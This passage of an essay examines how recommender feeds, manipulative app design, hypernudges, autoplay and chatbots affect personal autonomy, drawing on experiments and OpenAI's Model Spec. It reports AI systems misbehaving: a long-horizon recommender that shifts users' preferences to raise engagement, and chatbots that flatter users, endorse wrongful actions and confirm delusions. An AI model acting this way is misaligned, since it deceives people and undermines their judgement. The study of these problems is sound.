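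They were most concerned about recommenders that use reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to maximise long-term engagement. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them. Such a recommender can therefore raise its score by moving people towards those preferences, even if nobody at the company intended it.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. They compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximises engagement at each step, with a long-horizon one. Then they trained a third system with a penalty for moving users away from preferences the researchers considered safe. The table gives the total value of what users chose, judged by three sets of preferences.

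| Judged by | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences users had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Preferences users started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under a random recommender | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system scores best of the three on the usual measure, shown in the first row, but the choices it led users to make had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. The short-sighted system also shifted users' preferences, though less, so ignoring the future is not enough to prevent the problem.

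The penalised system does well in the lower two rows partly because Carroll and colleagues trained it to, so its loss of engagement is more informative. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or almost 30 percent. They describe this loss as slight, but few companies would. More encouragingly, the penalty still worked when they trained the system on users simulated from the logs and then tested it on the "true" artificial users.

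Carroll and colleagues also designed the test to reward manipulation. They made users behave more predictably in certain regions of preference space, so the long-horizon system could benefit from shifting users' preferences there. The results show that such a system can exploit this kind of opportunity, but the researchers acknowledge that not every real setting provides one.

### Which preferences count as the baseline

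Penalizing a system for changing people's preferences requires a standard to compare those preferences against. Carroll and colleagues call their first standard, the preferences people start with, "very crude". People's tastes change all the time without software, and a penalty based on this standard would push the system to keep them fixed.

Their second standard is how preferences would develop "naturally", ideally in someone who could see and consider everything available. No such person exists, so they use someone who receives random recommendations instead. This removes the recommender's influence but not the influence of whoever filled the catalogue. If most of the videos on a platform are about gambling, most of a random feed will be too.

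In the poker example, the man's interest should be 0.20 if the baseline is his starting point, or 0.26 if it is a random feed in which poker is one of ten equally common topics. He wants it to be zero, but neither baseline takes that wish into account, because Carroll and colleagues use "preferences" to mean whatever drives choices in the moment. They acknowledge that this doesn't capture long-term preferences well. They propose using a baseline to flag changes that deserve further investigation, and a rough one may be good enough for that. They also propose using it as a training target, which is riskier because the recommender then actively steers people towards it.

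Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, worked with an Indian video platform to test random recommendation. The platform replaced the personalised feed with random posts for 2 million users and kept the usual ranking for 6 million others. Over a month, users with the random feed spent 35 percent less time on the platform and saw 27 percent fewer toxic posts, but they became 18 percent more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one. A survey found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups, and it was precise enough to rule out changes of five percentage points.

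Kalra concludes that behaviour on the platform comes mainly from tastes people already have. In the model Kalra fitted to the data, a 1 percent fall in exposure to toxic posts reduces sharing of them by only 0.16 percent. In the poker example, a 1 percent cut in poker's share of the feed, starting from 0.50, would reduce the man's interest by 0.6 percent. Sharing and interest are different things, but the comparison suggests that my invented loop may be much stronger than the real one. On the other hand, these users already had experience of the personalised feed, so the experiment can't tell where their tastes came from. (They had also agreed to take part only through the platform's terms of service, which would not satisfy a hospital ethics committee.)

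### Switching the ranking off and on

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. They recruited around 40,000 volunteers for the three-month study, according to the press report *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023).

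The people Guess and colleagues moved spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and more content from moderate friends. Yet their political knowledge, positions on issues, and affective polarization (the gap between how people feel about their own party and the other one) did not change significantly.

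The study only tested what happens when ranking stops, which limits its value as evidence for the conclusion many readers drew, that ranking has little effect on political views. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of turning ranking on as well as off. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned active American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, roughly a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the study.

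Among that quarter, switching to the ranked feed increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, these users were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president favourably. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on any of these opinions. Neither switch significantly affected party identification, affective polarization or wellbeing.

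Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed showed more posts by political activists and 58 percent fewer by news organisations. People who switched to it began following more conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in a chronological feed as well. People who switched the ranking off kept following the same accounts. In the poker example, the man's interest falls back to 0.20 as soon as he stops seeing poker, but he would keep seeing it if he had followed six poker players in the meantime.

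This is good evidence that ranking can change opinions, but weaker evidence that the changes last. Nobody in the experiment switched the ranking on and then off, so Gauthier and colleagues infer persistence from two different groups of people. Those on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default, and they may differ in ways the researchers could not measure, such as the desire for control that Gauthier and colleagues mention. The effects also seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents, and they may be specific to X as it was in 2023.

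A study of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, offers more direct evidence of persistence, though in habits rather than opinions. In *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022), researchers paid some participants to turn off personalisation for four weeks and others to stop using the app. Afterwards, the first group used Douyin less than the control group did, while the second returned to its old habits. Opinion polarisation did not change in either group.

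### Changing the ranking instead of removing it

More recent experiments have kept the ranking but changed what it promotes. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), researchers raised or lowered the amount of hostile political content in people's X feeds and found that this changed how those people felt about the other party. The researchers did not test whether the changes lasted.

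Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and longer test, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 US election. A browser extension applied one of five alternative rankings, most of which favoured posts likely to reduce hostility between the parties. On average, affective polarization fell by 0.03 standard deviations, including a drop of about 1.5 degrees in the gap between participants' warmth towards the two parties, measured on a 100-degree scale. Stray and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The extension worked only on desktop computers, which probably weakened the effect. The final survey took place while the new rankings were still running, so this study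 can't show whether the change would last after they stopped either.

All these experiments changed some users' feeds and left everyone else's as they were. Milli and colleagues point out that the Facebook and Instagram study therefore leaves out any effect ranking has on what people post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn from ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes the supply of posts for everyone. Someone who switches to a chronological feed still reads posts that other people wrote with the ranking in mind. The experiments may therefore underestimate the total effect of ranking, though they can't show by how much.

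### When a changed preference is a loss of autonomy

People also change their minds after a good seminar or a long conversation with a friend, and few people think this harms their autonomy. So someone whose preferences were changed by a feed hasn't necessarily been wronged.

One answer, close to Christman's, is to ask whether the person would endorse the new preference on reflection. The gambler's growing interest in poker fails this test because he wishes he didn't have it, while a new interest in gardening would probably pass. The test gives the right result in both cases and leaves the judgement to the person concerned.

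But the feed may have shaped the reflection too, just as the drinker's craving leads him to approve of drinking. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports a poll in which Americans preferred chronological feeds to ranked ones by 46 to 26 percent, but the heaviest users preferred ranked feeds by 44 to 38. Perhaps people who like ranked feeds use social media more, or perhaps heavy use teaches people to like them, and we can't tell which from their endorsement alone.

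Defenders of the endorsement view can reply that the person must also accept how the preference came about. In *Safeguarding Autonomy*, Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona (2025) connect this idea with Gerald Dworkin's procedural independence, which concerns how people come to identify a desire as their own. Lara and del Valle go further and ask that desires arise independently of avoidable external influences. That is too strict, because it would exclude desires that arise through the influence of a piano teacher. A more reasonable test is whether the person would still accept the preference if they knew what had produced it.

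This leads to a second answer, that influence is acceptable when it is open. A piano teacher can announce on the first day that she hopes her pupils will come to love Bach, and the lessons will work just as well. Many philosophers regard hidden influence as a form of manipulation. But influence can be partly open. The participants in the X experiment knew which feed they were on, but they could not have learned from that alone that the ranking hid more than half of the posts from news organisations.

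Openness is also neither necessary nor sufficient for an influence to respect autonomy. Children pick up their parents' tastes without anyone noticing, and a gambler can be hooked on a slot machine even if he knows exactly how it works. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues cite the philosopher Robert Noggle's view that manipulation may sometimes even improve autonomy. An example might be a friend secretly blocking poker streams on the man's phone, though the man could still reasonably resent not being asked.

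The third answer is that influence respects autonomy if the influencer has the right aim. A good teacher wants her pupils to learn to judge for themselves, even if they come to disagree with her, while a platform mostly wants its users to come back. This explains much of the difference in how people feel about the two. But aim fails as a test of autonomy. Parents with the best intentions can indoctrinate a child, and the long-horizon recommender in Carroll and colleagues' simulation had no intentions but still changed its simulated users' preferences, because doing so raised its score.

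Aims still matter because they affect what happens when a person tries to change back. If the man says he is tired of poker, a friend will drop the subject. A system that maximises his viewing time will drop it only if something else holds him longer. *When 'For You' Isn't for You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar on TikTok. Marking videos "Not Interested", an option buried in the interface, was the most effective way for an account to reject a topic. When accounts stopped signalling their lack of interest, the topic came to dominate many of their feeds again.

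Of the three answers, endorsement comes closest to describing what a person loses, provided they know how the preference arose and have a real chance to undo it. By this standard, the X experiment does not show a loss of autonomy. Some participants may have read arguments they found convincing and followed people they wanted to hear more from, which is ordinary persuasion. Others might have objected if they had known what the ranking promoted and hid. Researchers could find out by explaining the ranking to participants at the end of such a study, then asking whether they stand by their new opinions and want to keep following the new accounts.

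## Influence by defaults, flattery and manipulation

Ordinary persuasion may have changed some opinions in the X experiment, but persuasion is only one way to influence people. A surgeon who wants a patient to have an operation can explain why it would help. She can also book it and tell him to ring if he wants to cancel, or say that 90 percent of patients survive and not mention that 10 percent die. Or she can threaten to stop treating him if he refuses.

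Beauchamp and Childress call the explanation persuasion, which works through the merit of the reasons and which they don't regard as controlling. The threat is coercion, which controls a person through a credible prospect of serious harm. Manipulation covers most influence between persuasion and coercion, including lies, omissions and slanted presentation such as the survival figure. The booking is a nudge, a term that the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised in 2008. A nudge steers choice by changing how options are presented, without removing any.

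A nudge can fall at different points on this scale, depending on how easily a person can refuse it. The booking hardly controls a patient who knows about it and can cancel with one call, but it is close to compulsion if nobody ever answers the phone.

The scale orders influences by how much they threaten a person's control, not by how bad they are. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that a violation of autonomy is more serious when it concerns something more important. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Charles Taylor, restricting someone's religion is serious, while making them stop at a red light barely counts, even though the law penalizes those who don't stop. By the same reasoning, manipulating someone out of their savings can be worse than many small acts of coercion.

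### What makes an influence manipulative

Platforms rarely threaten their users, so most disputes about them are about manipulation. EU law prohibits some manipulative AI, so how manipulation is defined has practical consequences.

Suppose the man who is trying to stop gambling still has a betting app on his phone. At 11 p.m. on payday, it offers him a free £10 bet that expires at midnight. The offer is genuine. The software timed the offer for then because his records show that he is most likely to give in late at night when he has just been paid.

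Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Online Manipulation* (2019), define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a person's weaknesses in decision-making. The man can see the offer and the deadline, but he can't see why they arrived at eleven, so the message counts as manipulative. This definition explains why personal data matter so much, since the app needs his records to find the hour when he is weak. But if the app adds a line explaining its timing, the influence is no longer hidden, and the message no longer counts as manipulative. This is an odd result, because a tired man with money in his account may place the bet anyway, and the app is exploiting him just as before.

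The philosopher Robert Noggle, in a survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, groups the competing accounts by what manipulation does on each. On some accounts, it bypasses reason. That fits subliminal advertising better than this message, because the man may well think about the offer before he accepts it. On others, it is pressure that falls short of coercion, but the pressure here is slight, because all he loses by refusing is a free bet.

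Noggle himself has defended a third view, that manipulation is a kind of trickery. The manipulator tries to give someone a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or misplaced attention. The countdown makes a £10 bet feel urgent to someone who has good reason to ignore it. On this account, the message is manipulative whether or not the app discloses its timing, and the account fits the case best. Applying it requires judging how much urgency the offer deserves, and people will disagree about that in less obvious cases.

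In a 2005 paper, Sarah Buss challenged the assumption, common in this debate, that manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy. A person can respond to a manipulative influence and still govern their own conduct. The man knows what a bet is, knows he has been trying to stop, and can put the phone down. If he bets, he may meet Beauchamp and Childress's conditions to a substantial degree. If he laughs at the message and goes to bed, he has lost no autonomy, but the message was still an attempt to manipulate him.

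Buss is right to separate whether the app manipulates him, which depends on how it tries to influence him, from whether his choice is autonomous, which depends on how he makes it. But her view is easier to defend for a single message than for an app that tries a different message every night and keeps whichever works. Such an app will eventually find him at a moment when he has much less control.

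All these accounts fit a human manipulator better than a program, which has no intention to exploit anyone. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that AI systems are not moral agents and so cannot literally respect or disrespect a person. But there are still facts about how such systems ought to be, and the people who design and use them have corresponding duties. People at the betting company can therefore fail in those duties by setting the software to maximise bets and letting it select the time, even if none of them thought of this man at eleven o'clock.

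### Hypernudges

The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the term "hypernudge" in 2017 for a nudge that software keeps adjusting to each person. A canteen that puts fruit at eye level shows everyone the same shelf, while an online service can arrange its options differently for each visitor and change them again after each choice.

Yeung describes a loop in which a service changes a person's options in response to that person's behaviour. The service also stores the behavioural data, which the company can use for other purposes, and compares it with everyone else's to improve its predictions about all of them. If a man ignores an offer, for example, his behaviour helps the system choose what to send next to him and to people like him.

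Personalisation can make weak messages more effective. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of an app's users respond better to deadlines and half to news of what their friends are doing. Users respond to 10 percent of messages of the right type and 2 percent of the wrong type. If the company sends everyone the same type, the response rate is 6 percent. If it learns which type works on each user and sends that one, the rate rises to 10 percent, an increase of two-thirds without stronger messages.

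The usual defence of nudges is that people can see them and object. A parent who dislikes how a school canteen arranges its food can photograph the shelf and complain. A hypernudge is personalised and updated over time, so the parent sees only their own version, which may have changed by the next day. An auditor would need the rule that selects each version, but a machine-learning system may not contain that rule in a readable form.

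Yeung's argument is about what such systems make possible, not how well they work. Most of the experiments on feeds found small effects on political opinion or none, which is a reason for caution. But getting someone to open an app is much easier than changing their politics, and companies can test ways to get people to open one millions of times a day.

The same technique could help the man. A bank could use his records to predict the same hour when he is vulnerable and offer to lock his gambling payments until morning. This also adjusts to him and exploits a regularity in his behaviour, but if he agreed to it and can switch it off, it respects his autonomy better because it serves an aim he has stated.

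### When doing nothing counts as a choice

When autoplay is the default, the next episode starts a few seconds after the last one ends, so viewers have to act to stop watching rather than to continue. Endless scrolling similarly removes a stopping point by loading more posts before the reader reaches the bottom of the page.

Both features also affect the data used for recommendations. A recommender that learns from viewing time counts another 40 minutes as a choice in favour of the series, even if the viewer was asleep.

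In Kleinberg and his co-authors' model of the impulsive and far-sighted selves, autoplay plausibly raises p, the probability that the user carries on after the far-sighted self has lost interest. In the earlier example, the far-sighted self stays for 10 items and gains 10. If p is 0.5, the user watches one more item on average, and the gain falls to 9. If autoplay raises p to 0.8 and the catalogue stays the same, the user watches four more items on average, and the gain falls to 6.

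People often want autoplay. Someone cooking to an album would be annoyed at having to approve every song. A setting to turn autoplay off formally preserves the viewer's choice, but the viewer has to find it, and the people who most need it are unlikely to look for it while the next episode is playing. A service could instead ask new users which they prefer and make neither the default.

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song report an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users in 2020. They gave some participants a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps. Nobody paid this group to use the tool, but their use of social media and similar apps fell by 16 percent, which suggests that some of them had been using their phones more than they wanted. The researchers paid other participants to cut back for a few weeks. Their use fell by 39 percent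 while the payments lasted and stayed below normal afterwards, which suggests that it had partly been a habit.

From these results, Allcott and his colleagues estimated that self-control problems caused 31 percent of social media use. That estimate depends on their economic model, but the experiment measured the effects of the limits and payments directly. It did not isolate the effects of autoplay or endless scrolling, and the apps have changed a lot since 2020. Still, it shows that many people will restrict their own future use when offered a convenient way to do so.

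### How training on approval rewards agreement

A chatbot can influence a person without ranking anything, because it answers in words and people ask it what to think and do. Developers train a language model on a large body of text. Many then collect human feedback by asking people to choose the better of two replies to the same question. A second model, called a preference model, learns to predict these choices, and the developers use its scores as a reward when they train the chatbot further.

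A standard way to turn choices into scores uses the formula

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r is the score of each reply. Suppose A tells someone that they handled a quarrel well, B points out that they started it, and people prefer A 60 percent of the time. The formula then gives A a score about 0.41 higher than B. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Without any restraint, it would end with a chatbot that always gives reply A, even though two people in five preferred B. In practice, developers usually penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its starting point, which weakens this effect. They also train on material written from their own principles, so approval is only part of the reward.

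Researchers call the resulting tendency to agree with or flatter users sycophancy. The problem resembles the one with clicks, but it arises even when people are asked for a considered judgement between two replies, so asking them is not enough to solve it.

### What flattering advice does to people

Earlier work on sycophancy mostly tested whether a model would agree with a false statement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, examined whether models endorse users' actions. A model can flatter a user while rejecting what they say. If someone writes that they think they did something wrong, the model may assure them that they did what was right for them.

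A study tested 11 models on three sets of questions. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 47 percent more than human advisers did. The second set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged that all of these posters were, but the models sided with them 51 percent of the time. In the third set, which described problematic actions, including deception and harm to other people, the models endorsed 47 percent of the actions.

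The Reddit figure should be read with care because the researchers chose only posts where the crowd blamed the poster, so any difference between model and crowd could only be leniency. Crowds on Reddit can also be harsh, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their human answers probably reflect American norms. The general advice questions, where humans endorsed the user 39 percent of the time, are a fairer comparison, and the models were more approving there too.

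Two experiments with 1,604 people then tested the effects of flattery. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in one of the Reddit disputes and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the crowd. In the second, 800 participants discussed a real past conflict of their own for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either flattering or not. All ratings used a scale from 1 to 7.

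| Effect of the flattering AI, compared with the other | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the replies | about 9% higher | about 9% higher |

Participants also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. These effects held across personality types, demographic groups and attitudes to AI. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or their point of view, which may partly explain the effects.

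The second experiment is more convincing because people were discussing their own lives, but its effects were much smaller. It measured what people said they were willing to do, and nobody checked whether they apologised. It also compared two chatbots, so some of the difference could come from the less flattering one persuading people that they were at fault. They may not have been, since only one party had described the conflict.

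Even so, the experiments reveal a problem for autonomy that concerns understanding. People who ask for an outside opinion take agreement as evidence that they are right. The chatbot's agreement is no evidence if it would have agreed with the other party just as readily, and they can't tell from their own conversation whether it would have. On Noggle's view this resembles trickery, since it produces more confidence than the facts support. It also counts as hidden influence, even if no one planned it, because approval ratings alone could have produced it.

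### A million and a half conversations

An experiment can show what flattery does, but not how often people encounter it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for flattery in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has inaccurate beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not authentically their own, or acts against their own values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince them that the forest is scrubland. It could lead them to put economic growth first when they care more about wildlife. Or they could see the forest accurately and care about it, but submit a comment drafted by the chatbot that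 misstates their position.

A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. The potential for reality distortion is severe when the AI confirms a delusion or makes up information. The potential for value judgement distortion is severe when the user systematically hands moral questions to the AI, and for action distortion it is severe when the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life. One Claude model filtered out conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". The researchers used software that summarised groups of conversations to avoid reading private ones.

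About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076 percent) showed severe potential for reality distortion. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, that comes to 76,000 a day. Severe potential for the other two kinds was rarer but still occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis.

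The rates vary widely by topic. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5 percent of those on health, and fewer than 1 percent of those on software. The overall rate is low partly because people use Claude so much for software, which made up about 40 percent of all the conversations.

The summaries describe what happened in the worst cases:

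- When reality was at stake, the AI usually did not invent anything. It agreed. Users described plots against them or a divine mission, and it replied with words like "CONFIRMED", after which many of them built further on the belief.
- On questions of value, users asked whether they were wrong or whether a partner was manipulative, and the AI gave firm verdicts on people it had heard about from one side only.
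- On actions, it wrote complete romantic messages, sometimes with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Users sent the messages with few changes and came back for the next one.

Sharma and colleagues also found some signs of actual distortion. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of one. Most of these users expressed no regret. In 0.018 percent, users had acted in ways they later disowned, typically by sending a message the AI had drafted, and some wrote "it wasn't me". These figures are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets a message has little reason to tell the chatbot.

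The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumb up or down. Approval was above average for conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions, and for those in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. It was well below average only where users had acted against their values or judgement, and this was often because they had already expressed regret. People can evidently object to a distortion once they notice it, but those who have adopted a false belief think it is true.

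In these rated conversations, risky patterns also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why. Users may have become more willing to confide in the AI, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

If developers trained directly on such ratings, they would reward the riskier conversations. The researchers tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models did the same. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select the best. The selected replies were about as disempowering as replies chosen without the model, so it neither encouraged disempowerment, as raw approval ratings might have, nor reduced it.

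The main figures measure risk, so 0.076 percent is not the share of conversations that harmed someone. They are also imprecise. The grading model came within one level of human graders more than 95 percent of the time, but on a four-level scale, a one-level error can confuse "moderate" with "severe". The study covers one company's chatbot and looks at each conversation separately, so it can't detect gradual changes in a person over months.

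### Choosing to defer

Sharma and colleagues raise the possibility that people may rate these conversations highly because they want someone else to decide, and say that deferring to others is not disempowering in itself. Beauchamp and Childress take the same view of patients who leave decisions to others. Someone who hates writing letters loses nothing they care about by having a chatbot write to their landlord.

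The study's grading scale doesn't always allow for this. It classes a user who knowingly lets the AI run much of their life as a severe case, whatever their reasons. The test of the preference model counted a direct answer to a moral question as disempowering, but not a refusal or a reply that returned the question to the user. But friends often answer such questions. A woman who asks whether her partner's behaviour is acceptable may need to hear that it isn't, and a chatbot that replies by asking about her values could leave her worse off. Sharma and colleagues accept something similar for people in acute crisis, for whom they put safety ahead of empowerment.

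The reply works well against much of what the study counts as potential distortion of values and actions, but it fails against flattery. Deferring to someone means letting their judgement replace one's own, and a sycophantic chatbot supplies no independent judgement. The man who asks it whether his colleagues are plotting against him, and is told that they are, thinks he has received a second opinion when the chatbot has mostly repeated his own suspicion.

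Deferring to a doctor is also reasonable partly because doctors train for years, answer to professional bodies, and have a duty to act in the patient's interest. A user can autonomously defer to a chatbot if they know roughly how reliable it is and can stop when they want to. Some users in the study said they could not think for themselves without it, so they may not be able to stop.

### Human agency in OpenAI's Model Spec

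Developers can also state how they want a model to behave and train it towards that. OpenAI does this with its Model Spec, a public document. On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

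The idea predates the heading. OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec*, which announced an earlier version, already said that models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* gives human autonomy as a reason for models to follow instructions instead of judging what is good for society. These two uses of autonomy can conflict, because users may give instructions that they would reject after thinking about them.

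The new version addresses this conflict directly. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that when a model privately decides what someone "really" wants, it substitutes its own judgement for theirs. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it and help them reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what they would decide as a decision they have made.

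The Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (日本時事新聞, 2026) gives a fuller account of the text. One example is a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and now wants a lava cake. Simply placing the order would ignore the earlier request and flatly refusing would give it too much weight, so the model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait a little before deciding.

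That answer makes sense for one cake, and it would suit the gambler who has asked not to see poker. It is less helpful by the tenth night, when he says "exception" out of habit. The participants in Allcott's experiment could set limits in advance, and some people will want a model to hold them to an earlier decision even when they argue. Perhaps they could ask for this explicitly, but the example doesn't settle how firmly the model should then resist. Mowshowitz complains more generally that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases.

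OpenAI's Model Spec also addresses flattery. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, although it can take a side when asked. It should encourage users' contact with other people, where that fits their goals, and not replace their relationships. Most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, so a company that builds a companion app on OpenAI's models may be able to relax some of them. OpenAI also says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

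Another of the new principles applies when a user has said they want to learn a skill and then asks the model to do the work. The model should briefly explain the trade-off, without lecturing, and let the user choose between handing over the task and working on it together. The user may have a good reason to hand it over, such as a deadline that night, and may have good reasons to do so again later.

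## Over-reliance and the loss of skill

Someone who has a model write one report to meet a deadline can still write the next one alone. If they hand over every report for two years, they may lose that ability and have little choice but to keep using the model.

Delegation can be autonomous, just as deferring to a doctor can. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues point out that full autonomy would mean controlling every part of one's life, and nobody has time for that. They want people to be able to decide when to give up control and in what form. On this view, delegation is autonomous when a person decides what to hand over and can take it back. Taking it back is harder, because the person has to notice that the system is doing badly, have some other way to get the work done, and remember enough to do it or to judge whoever does.

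### Forced and passive over-reliance

Subías-Beltrán and colleagues distinguish two kinds of over-reliance. In forced over-reliance, a person has to use a system to keep taking part in an activity. Suppose a girl's football club announces its matches only on one social media platform. Her father may dislike the platform and distrust its feed, but if he leaves, she misses matches. "Over-reliance" is a slightly odd word for this, since he relies on the platform only as much as the club makes him. He lacks an alternative, and learning how the feed works would not give him one.

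In passive over-reliance, people could rely on a system less but don't, because they are overconfident in it or tired of supervising it. A woman who lets an AI assistant pay her household bills might check every payment in the first month and approve them all unread by the sixth. If she believes the assistant never makes mistakes, evidence of its mistakes might lead her to start checking again. If she suspects it makes some but is tired of checking forty payments, she needs less to check, such as a list of only the unusual ones.

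### How automation bias arises

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms of it that researchers first found in settings such as aviation. In one, the system fails to flag a problem and the user overlooks it too. For example, the assistant might not notice that the electricity company has charged the woman twice. In the other, the user acts on wrong advice, as the woman might if the assistant recommended a more expensive tariff. She is less likely to catch the double charge, because nothing on the screen prompts her to question the bill.

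An example with invented numbers shows why people come to rely on an assistant in this way. Suppose the assistant catches 90 percent of billing errors, the woman alone would catch 80 percent, and each misses errors independently of the other. If both check everything, only 2 percent of errors get through. If she looks only at what the assistant flags, 10 percent do. That is still better than the 20 percent she would miss alone, so checking only the flagged items is fairly sensible for bills, though it would be alarming in a doctor looking for tumours. But if a year without practice cuts her own rate to 60 percent and the assistant then stops working, she will miss 40 percent of errors, twice as many as before she began using it.

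According to Bengio and colleagues, people follow an AI system's wrong advice because they overlook signs of error or think its judgement is better than their own. A preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts this bias.

### From a robot in a fire to advice from language models

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes a well-known early demonstration of over-reliance. Each participant first saw how a robot behaved in an ordinary task. The researchers then staged a fire, with artificial smoke and alarms, and watched whether the participant followed the robot's directions. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers could put people off following the robot only by having it make errors during the emergency itself. Even then, some people followed it the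 wrong way, in some cases towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Computerworld (2016) reports that in other experiments, without the emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

So the urgency seems to have mattered more than general trust in robots. The researchers also suggested that participants may have guessed they were in no danger, thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment, or followed it out of politeness. Participants who were only being polite would not have been over-relying on the robot.

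More recent experiments have tested advice that people have time to think about. In one that Bengio and colleagues describe, 2,784 people did a labelling task with suggestions they were told came from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. These two results closely match the weariness and overconfidence behind passive over-reliance. In another experiment, people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted towards the opinions it suggested, both in their text and in their own views.

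Doctors can rely on AI too much or too little. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies in which people reading medical images became much less accurate when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Even physicians trained in AI literacy followed a language model's wrong advice. But in a randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92 percent, so those physicians apparently relied on it too little, at least on written cases.

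Telling people to trust AI less would therefore be poor advice. Sánchez instead recommends "calibrated reliance", in which a doctor forms a hypothesis before consulting the system, treats its output as one piece of evidence, and investigates any disagreement. The doctor would still make the judgement, but Sánchez presents this as a conceptual framework and does not claim that it improves results for patients.

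### The Polish colonoscopy study

These experiments measure how people perform with a system, but not whether they get worse at working without it. The most discussed evidence on this loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can mark suspected ones on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

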